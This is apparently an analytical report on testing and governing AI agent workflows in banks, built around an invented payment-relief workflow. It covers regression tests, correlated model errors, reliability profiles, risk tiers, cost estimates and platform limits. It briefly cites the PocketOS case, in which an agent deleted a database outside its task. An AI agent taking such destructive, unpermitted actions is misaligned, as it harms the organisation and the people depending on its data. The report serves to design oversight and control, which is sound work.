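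Testing a small change doesn't always require a full set of correct answers. As with a new model version, the bank can compare decisions before and after the edit and read only the letters whose decision changed. Because answers vary even when nothing has been edited, it first has to measure how many decisions change between two runs of the same version. *AgentAssay* (2026) runs each test several times so that one lucky run isn't enough, and passes an agent only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the required level.

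The same method can reveal an update that the vendor didn't announce. If an update changes 5% of decisions, a nightly run of 100 old letters has a 99% chance of including at least one whose decision changes.

A fixed test set becomes a less reliable measure of errors if the team uses it to improve the prompt. Suppose the test finds six errors in 300 letters, and the builder rewrites the prompt until all 300 come out right. This doesn't show that the error rate is now below 1%, because the builder fitted the prompt to those letters. The bank would need to test new letters to show that. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for a similar reason, and the bank could hide some letters from the operations team.

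### Why many workflows can fail together

Suppose the bank has 40 workflows instead of one, all using the same language model, and each has passed its own test. Then the vendor releases an update that makes the model read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. Every workflow that depends on dates could start making mistakes at the same time.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model such shared faults mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They conclude that monitoring can't remove the risk, and that institutions have to limit their dependence on a single language model beforehand. They use illustrative numbers and have not yet fitted the mathematical model to real data.

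The correlation between errors doesn't have to be close to perfect to matter. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent judges a group of *n* judges is worth when the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For the main group of ten judges, the correlation *ρ* was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five.

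A second provider's model would protect the bank against an outage or a faulty update at the first provider, but it gives less protection against ordinary misreadings. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between providers (0.42) as between three Google models (0.40). In one group of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although they came from three companies.

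Similar errors at different organisations can also lead all of them to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview at any firm. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Some of the difference is legitimate, because good judges would also agree that certain applicants don't suit the job. But if one bank's model misreads a borrower's letter, the next bank's model may well misread it too.

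Testing each workflow separately can also miss faults in a shared platform, such as the excessive access mentioned earlier. Hsu and colleagues propose assessing the platform itself and recording which agents depend on which components, so that a change to one component triggers retests only of the agents that use it. The bank could also try a new model version on a few low-stakes workflows before moving the rest to it.

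The bank also needs to plan for several workflows stopping at once. If only the payment-relief workflow fails, the operations team may be able to answer 80 letters a day by hand. If all 40 workflows fail on the same morning, several fallback plans may depend on the same few clerks.

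## What should be the minimum before a workflow may decide?

Few organisations would test a meeting summariser as thoroughly as a tool that refuses loans, nor do they need to. They need a way to decide which checks every workflow needs and which only the dangerous ones need. Several proposals from 2026, all voluntary, try to provide one. The most detailed is the Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues circulated for comment in September.

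### The Agent Reliability Profile

A Profile summarises the evidence about one deployment. It rests on a claim narrow enough to disprove, namely that the system works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. Hsu and colleagues call these four conditions axes and write the boundary of a deployment *D* as *S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*). The claim does not cover anything the system does outside that boundary.

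| Axis | What the invented bank might claim | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (*T*) | A clerk reviews and approves every letter and every change to a loan record | Approval logs show that clerks accept drafts by reflex |
| Setting, or "operational design domain" (*O*) | Letters from personal borrowers with an existing loan, under the current relief policy | The workflow answers a letter about a business loan instead of stopping |
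| Permitted and forbidden actions (*A*⁺, *A*⁻) | It may read accounts, draft letters and, after approval, record a payment pause and send the letter. It may not close accounts or move money | The workflow's login can close an account |
| Controls, or "control envelope" (*C*) | A restricted login, complete logs and a daily limit on letters | The limit appears in the documents but not in the running software |

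The draft supplies a vocabulary for each axis, so that two banks would describe the same deployment in the same words. Besides its tiers of autonomy and classes of action, it has 55 named controls and a preliminary list of 52 uses in finance, including "collections and hardship". A Profile must also show whether each entry comes from a measurement, the software's settings, a document or a statement by the owner. If the bank's policy allows the workflow only to read accounts but its login also lets it change them, the Profile must show the conflict.

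Assurance has three levels. At Level 1 (asserted), software compiles the bank's documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result as a description of what the bank believes it has deployed. Nobody runs the system at this level. At Level 2 (validated), the bank tests the deployment in its own environment. At Level 3 (verified), a qualified outside assessor runs the tests and signs the report. An assessor can also run the agent in a shared test environment so that banks can compare results, but this doesn't raise the level, because the shared environment differs from the bank's own.

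Each axis has its own level, and the lowest becomes the headline:

*L*(headline) = min{*L*(*T*), *L*(*O*), *L*(*A*), *L*(*C*)}

Suppose an outside assessor has verified the payment-relief workflow's permitted actions and its controls, the bank has done its own test of the setting, and nobody has checked whether the clerk reads the drafts. The levels are 3, 3, 2 and 1, and the lowest sets the overall level, so the workflow is at Level 1. Using the average of 2.25 would let good evidence about the login make up for having none about the clerk.

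A Profile also expires. In the draft's two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, the Profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes sooner. A deployment with no usable claim gets the status U, for "unprofiled", as the payment-relief workflow would have on the day it refused the borrower. The institution must then fix the gap, suspend the workflow or formally accept a high risk.

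A Profile doesn't set a minimum standard by itself. Hsu and colleagues let the institution, a regulator or a standards body decide which level a given use requires. The institution also chooses its own controls, and the Profile only records whether they are real. Fairness and consumer law are outside its scope, so a Level 3 workflow could still discriminate.

By early December 2026, there was no sign of a published trial or a detailed outside critique. Hsu and colleagues plan to start by checking whether different reviewers classify the same deployment the same way. They would stop if even Level 1 Profiles proved expensive or of no use in decisions. They have not decided who would qualify as an independent assessor.

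MLCommons, the non-profit consortium behind the draft, runs widely used speed tests for AI hardware. In its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), it offers itself as a neutral party that could pool the cost of testing. It sells no AI products itself, but many of its more than 125 members and partners do, and it would probably build the shared tests it recommends.

### Ranking agents by the harm they could do

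Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, start from bank practice instead. Their August 2026 paper keeps the banks' sequence of steps but ranks agents by autonomy, reversibility and reach of harm. It measures autonomy by the number of steps an agent takes between human checkpoints. Two agents that run on the same language model can therefore need very different checks.

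Nagaraj and Lee also replace one part of bank practice, which is holding capital to absorb losses on loans. Money can't restore a deleted database or a repossessed home, so they argue that a bank has to make irreversibly harmful actions impossible rather than detect them or pay for them afterwards.

Their invented numerical example shows the reasoning. Suppose 0.59% of an agent's runs end in a catastrophe that costs at least $50,000, and the bank will tolerate an average loss of $2,500 across the worst 1% of runs. Catastrophes make up about 59% of those worst runs, so the average loss is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or nearly $30,000. Better handling of recoverable losses can't bring this average down to $2,500.

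The argument assumes that a reviewer can't stop the catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review stops a share *q* of such actions, the minimum loss is multiplied by 1 − *q*. If the reviewer stops 60%, the minimum loss is still about $12,000, and the reviewer would have to stop about 92% to bring it within the limit. For most approval steps, nobody knows whether the share is 20% or 90%, so removing the permission is safer wherever the work doesn't need it.

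It is harder to say how reversible a refusal of payment relief is, because that depends on how quickly someone finds the mistake. The bank can easily reverse the refusal in the first week, but not after the borrower has defaulted and lost a home. A fast appeal gives the bank a chance to correct the mistake while it still can.

### When a click lowers the score

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj turn a similar ranking into a number. They rate an agent's potential harm (*I*) from 1 to 10 and its autonomy (*A*) from 1 to 5, then add a score for its tools (*W*), which gives irreversible tools the most weight and is capped at 20:

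*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *W*

An agent that scores 28.5 or more goes into the top tier. It must pass tests with hostile inputs and have at least 500 recorded runs as a baseline for later monitoring. An agent that scores below 15.2 goes into the bottom tier and needs only 50 runs and a check of its outputs.

If a person must approve every action, *A* is 1. Even with the worst possible harm and the highest tool score, the agent then scores only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in the bottom tier. With no human review, the same agent would score 38, the maximum. So requiring a clerk's approval could move a workflow that makes 20,000 loan decisions a year from the heaviest checks to the lightest, even if the clerk approves every decision without reading it.

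Aldridge and Krawciw's scoring method has a milder version of the problem. They take a weighted average of four ratings from 1 to 3, for autonomy, reversibility, reach and how often the agent's policy changes, and suggest mandatory controls for scores of 2.5 or higher. With equal weights, an agent with the worst rating, 3, for both reversibility and reach, a 2 for policy changes and a 1 for autonomy would score 2.25, so the controls would not be mandatory.

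Hsu's *9 seconds*, an essay on the PocketOS deletion, proposes the better rule of classifying a system by its "capability under foreseeable failure". One foreseeable failure is that a clerk stops reading drafts before approving them. An organisation should therefore treat a workflow with an approval step as one that makes the decisions itself, until a test with planted errors shows that the approvers catch most of the wrong drafts.

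Other documents also scale the checks to the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent that depend on its autonomy, its abilities and the sensitivity of its field. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, a companion page to a research paper, sorts agents into four tiers, from "assistive" to "critical autonomous". The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests, because Nagaraj co-wrote two of the proposals and Szpruch is an author of both the Profile draft and the paper behind the companion page.

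### A graded minimum

The Profile provides a falsifiable claim, and Nagaraj and Lee provide a ranking by harm. Together, they suggest the minimum in the table below, where each grade includes everything above it. Nobody has tried this combination, so the lines between grades are a matter of judgement.

| Applies to | Requirement | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every workflow | A named owner | Nobody can stop the workflow or reopen its decisions | Judgement; studies of personal accountability in banks are weak |
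| | A written purpose | A drafting aid gradually becomes a decision-maker | Judgement |
| | A list of forbidden actions, which the login cannot perform | An agent deletes or changes something outside its task | One well-documented accident, PocketOS |
| | An inventory entry | Risk staff and complaints officers don't know that the workflow exists | Judgement; JPMorgan's spreadsheet shows that listing is not enough |
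| Workflows that influence a consequential decision | A test on real past cases, with a pass mark set beforehand | The workflow makes the same mistake repeatedly | Strong: several incidents, and the statistics of sampling |
| | Logs of inputs, versions, drafts and approvals | Nobody can reconstruct a decision | Case evidence: the court in the humanities grants case needed months to get the facts |
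| | A rule on what triggers a retest | A new model or prompt makes the old result invalid | Good: developers report that new models break working agents |
| Workflows that decide, or act irreversibly | A tester who did not build it | Builders overlook or excuse their own mistakes | Indirect: spreadsheet builders are overconfident |
| | A parallel run | Old cases differ from new ones, or reviewers' corrections hide the errors | Mostly judgement |
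| | A tested way to stop and undo | Harm continues after someone finds the fault | Case evidence: PocketOS's old backup, and Wells Fargo's second count of victims |
| | An appeal to a person who can change the result | The organisation never hears about its errors | Mixed: appeals correct some errors, but few people appeal |

The owner shouldn't choose the grade alone, because a higher grade means more work. Someone outside the team can usually choose it by asking what happens to a person if the output is wrong and nobody notices, and whether anyone could correct the mistake a month later.

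A pass mark is useful only if the organisation sets it before seeing the results. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes software that enforces preset pass marks. An agent that passes at least 95% of simulated cases may run, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs an authorised person's consent, and the software blocks any that scores lower. This prevents a team from rationalising a launch after a bad result, but the thresholds are lenient. At 95%, the payment-relief workflow could make 1,000 wrong decisions a year.

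An average can also improve while some people do worse. *ZeroGate* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents do, advises buyers to state in advance which groups may benefit from a pilot and which must not end up worse off. It also recommends that someone independent supply the expected decisions and that a named person be responsible for reversing the change. For the invented bank, one group to protect might be borrowers whose letters give several reasons for hardship, since the model is most likely to make mistakes on these letters.

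*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's old settings doesn't reverse what it has already done in the outside world. If the bank restores last month's prompt, that doesn't withdraw the refusal letters sent to borrowers since then. To undo the harm, the bank has to find those borrowers, reopen their requests, correct their loan records and cancel any late fees.

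People's ability to stop a workflow also needs to be tested. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, would test whether people can still approve, pause and terminate an agent's work during long tasks. It also warns that a reviewer may be able to reject an implausible final answer but have no way to see that the agent failed to retrieve a document several steps earlier.

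### What the minimum would cost the invented bank

The payment-relief workflow decides in practice unless there is evidence that its clerk catches errors, so it needs everything in the table. The operations manager could be the owner. The purpose might read: "Drafts decisions on requests for payment relief from personal borrowers, under the current policy." The forbidden actions would include closing accounts, changing interest rates and writing to anyone except the borrower.

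For the main test, two experienced employees decide 300 old letters without seeing the workflow's drafts. The bank could allow the workflow at most six errors, since that result would support a claim that its error rate is below 4%. Clerks decided the same letters at the time, so the two employees' answers also show how often the clerks were wrong, which gives the bank a human baseline with little extra work.

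The hours below are rough estimates, not measurements. They assume five minutes to decide a letter and ten to settle a disagreement.

| Task before launch | Basis of the estimate | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, purpose, forbidden actions, inventory entry | A short meeting and a form | 4 |
| Correct answers for 300 old letters | Two readers, and a third for about 15 disagreements | 53 |
| Running the test and reading the errors | Part of one day | 5 |
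| Logs and a retest rule | Two days of technical work and a page of text | 18 |
| Independent tester | Three days | 24 |
| Four-week parallel run | About 130 disagreements, and 100 cases where both agreed | 30 |
| Stop-and-undo drill | Three people for a day | 24 |
| Appeal route | Two days to set it up and brief staff | 16 |
| **Total** | | **174** |

That adds up to a little over four weeks of one person's time. The work in the first row takes half a day, and the bank could stop there for a workflow that sorts meeting notes.

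Running the controls might take another 310 hours a year: about 100 for rechecking five decisions a day, 40 for four retests, 20 for planted errors and 150 for appeals. Appeals would take 150 hours if the workflow refused 6,000 borrowers a year, 5% of them appealed, and each appeal took half an hour.

Whether the workflow is worth running with these checks depends on how much time the model itself saves. Saving three minutes on each of 20,000 letters would free 1,000 hours a year, easily enough to cover the checks. But if only one of those minutes comes from the model and the rest from a better screen, the model saves about 330 hours, and the checks take nearly all of them. The bank should then keep the screen and let people make the decisions. A workflow that is worth running only if nobody tests it mostly shifts costs from the bank to borrowers.

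The bank could reduce the work by letting the workflow decide only the applications that should most clearly be granted. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) includes this choice in its checklist, under which organisations define which decisions need review beforehand, which need it afterwards and which need none.

Facts in the letter should trigger human review, not only low confidence from the model. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that agents' stated confidence now matches their overall accuracy better than it did, but that agents have not consistently become better at predicting which tasks they will fail.

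### Cost and delay

The checks would add perhaps eight weeks to a project that took two. That would delay the bank's savings, but the more serious objection is that it could harm borrowers. If the clerks get 10% of requests wrong and the workflow gets 4% wrong, answering 3,200 letters by hand during those eight weeks would produce 192 more wrong decisions than using the workflow.

But the bank doesn't know the workflow is better until it has run the test. If the rates are reversed, launching immediately causes the 192 errors. The test on old letters takes perhaps two weeks and removes most of this uncertainty. If the workflow does much better than the clerks on the test, the bank has a good reason to shorten the parallel run, or to let the workflow start granting requests while people still decide the refusals. But it shouldn't skip the test, which is the easiest way to find out whether delay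 is harmful.

### Rules that push use underground

Staff who expect a long form may use a personal AI account instead, leaving the bank knowing even less about how they use AI. The Community Bank leak shows that people go around approved tools, but it doesn't show that a registration rule made them do it. Nobody seems to have measured how inventories affect hidden use of AI. The closest evidence is the finding that staff largely ignored the rules for spreadsheets, which suggests that long rules don't work but is weak evidence about short ones.

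For this reason, the requirements for every workflow have to stay very light. For a simple tool, they should fit on one screen, and the platform can fill in much of that screen. Registering should also give the employee something useful, such as a connection to the company's data or help when the prompt breaks, because a team that can build faster by declaring its tool has less reason to hide it.

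Teams may be tempted to understate what a workflow does, because writing "helps draft letters" on the form lets them avoid the heavier checks and eight weeks of work. No form can prevent that, so risk staff would still have to trace some actual refusals back to their source.

### Paperwork without testing

A minimum standard can become a set of documents that nobody acts on, and this could happen with the Profile. At Level 1 nobody runs the system, yet the result is a signed, dated document with a version number, which a busy committee might easily mistake for a pass. Hsu and colleagues reduce this risk by labelling the document self-reported and stating that nobody has tested anything.

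An organisation can protect itself further by requiring test results and accepting no document in their place. For each workflow that influences consequential decisions, the inventory should list the number of cases tested, the number wrong, the pass mark and the date. If those fields are empty, the workflow can't decide anything. An auditor can then pick an entry, ask for ten of the test letters and rerun them, which takes an hour and is much harder to fake than a policy.

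Some of the paperwork would probably still be worthless. The log and the test set are useful even if nobody reads the rest, so they should come first when time is short.

### Small firms

A charity that awards 200 hardship grants a year can't collect 300 recent cases, and it may have only three employees. But a small organisation can harm an applicant as much as a large one can, so exempting small organisations altogether would be a mistake. Britain's SS1/23 already leaves this gap for smaller lenders.

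Small organisations can more easily keep decisions with a person. At four applications a week, someone at the charity can decide every one and use the model to extract facts and word the letter. If the charity wants the workflow to decide, it could test it on 100 old applications with two readers in about 17 hours, and ask a trustee or a neighbouring charity to choose the cases and judge the results. Even if the test found no errors, the true error rate could be up to 3%, or six wrong grant decisions a year, but the charity would have time to look at each appeal closely.

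MLCommons argues that no single organisation can efficiently bear the cost of building realistic tests, and that neutral bodies should spread it. Shared tests would help check general skills, such as reading a rambling letter correctly, but would be less help in checking the decision itself, because each lender or charity has its own policy. A test built for other organisations would not reveal the mistake in the invented bank's prompt.

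### Checking each workflow or limiting them all at once

Fully testing 1,000 workflows at 174 hours each would take 100 people about a year. A bank with thousands of employees building agents can't do that, and most of the agents wouldn't justify the effort. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a separate Baseline Profile for a shared platform.

The Baseline Profile limits everything people build on the platform. No agent can act with more autonomy than the platform allows, reach data outside its authorised context or take an action outside the permitted set. The software must make these violations impossible, because a policy against them is not enough. Testers try to get past the limits, since a single success would disprove the claim that the software prevents violations.

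Each agent's Profile then refers to the Baseline. An outside assessor can verify the platform once, while the agents on it stay at Level 1 unless their risk justifies a higher level. However, a serious fault in the platform voids all those Profiles on the same day.

In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator published a related scheme, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Before an agent acts, software checks the agent's identity and authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds. The software then approves the action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or allows it but flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. SAFR is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

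Limits like these would very likely have saved PocketOS's database, but they would not have helped the borrower refused in March, because the workflow broke no limit when it sent the wrong letter.

So a bank needs both platform limits and tests of individual workflows, and it can use the limits to trigger the tests. By default, an agent on the platform could read and draft but not change customer records or write to customers. A team that wanted those permissions would have to request them, and the request would start the test. Somebody outside the team would notice the request, whereas the operations team moved from trial to routine use gradually, without any event that an outsider would notice. This arrangement wouldn't catch an employee who copies drafts into letters by hand, because that needs no permission.

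### Mandatory or voluntary

Banks have their own reasons to test agents that could lose them money. They have much weaker reasons to check for wrongly refused loans, because the borrower bears most of the harm and rarely finds out. Voluntary standards work best when skipping them harms the firm, so they are less suited to preventing wrong refusals.

Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about a different harm, cyber-attacks on firms that share an AI model. In their mathematical model, each firm spends too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to the others. The result follows from their assumptions and not from data, but the same logic is familiar from pollution and vaccination.

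There are also reasonable arguments against making the minimum a legal requirement. Nobody has tried the Profile or knows the right pass marks, and a regulator that wrote today's test methods into law might make them hard to change. The humanities grants case showed that a legal duty doesn't guarantee testing, since federal rules on AI were already in place. A firm under a detailed rule may also do only what the rule requires.

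These objections apply mostly to methods. For any workflow that decides about a person's money, work or rights, a rule could require an owner, an inventory entry, a test on real cases against a pass mark set in advance, and an appeal. It could leave the number of test cases, the software and the form of the report to voluntary standards, which can change every year. A regulator could ask for the results and question a lenient pass mark, as it would question a lenient lending policy.

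Voluntary rules are probably enough for workflows that affect only the organisation using them. A company that lets an untested agent reorganise its own files will soon discover the mistake and bear the consequences itself.

MLCommons says that uncertainty about how regulators will react is holding many banks back from using agents. If so, a short mandatory minimum might speed up adoption, because banks would know what examiners would ask for. But MLCommons would benefit from demand for standard tests, so its claim isn't enough evidence on its own. A regulator could find out by asking a few banks to apply the minimum to workflows they already run, then counting the hours it took and the wrong decisions the banks found.
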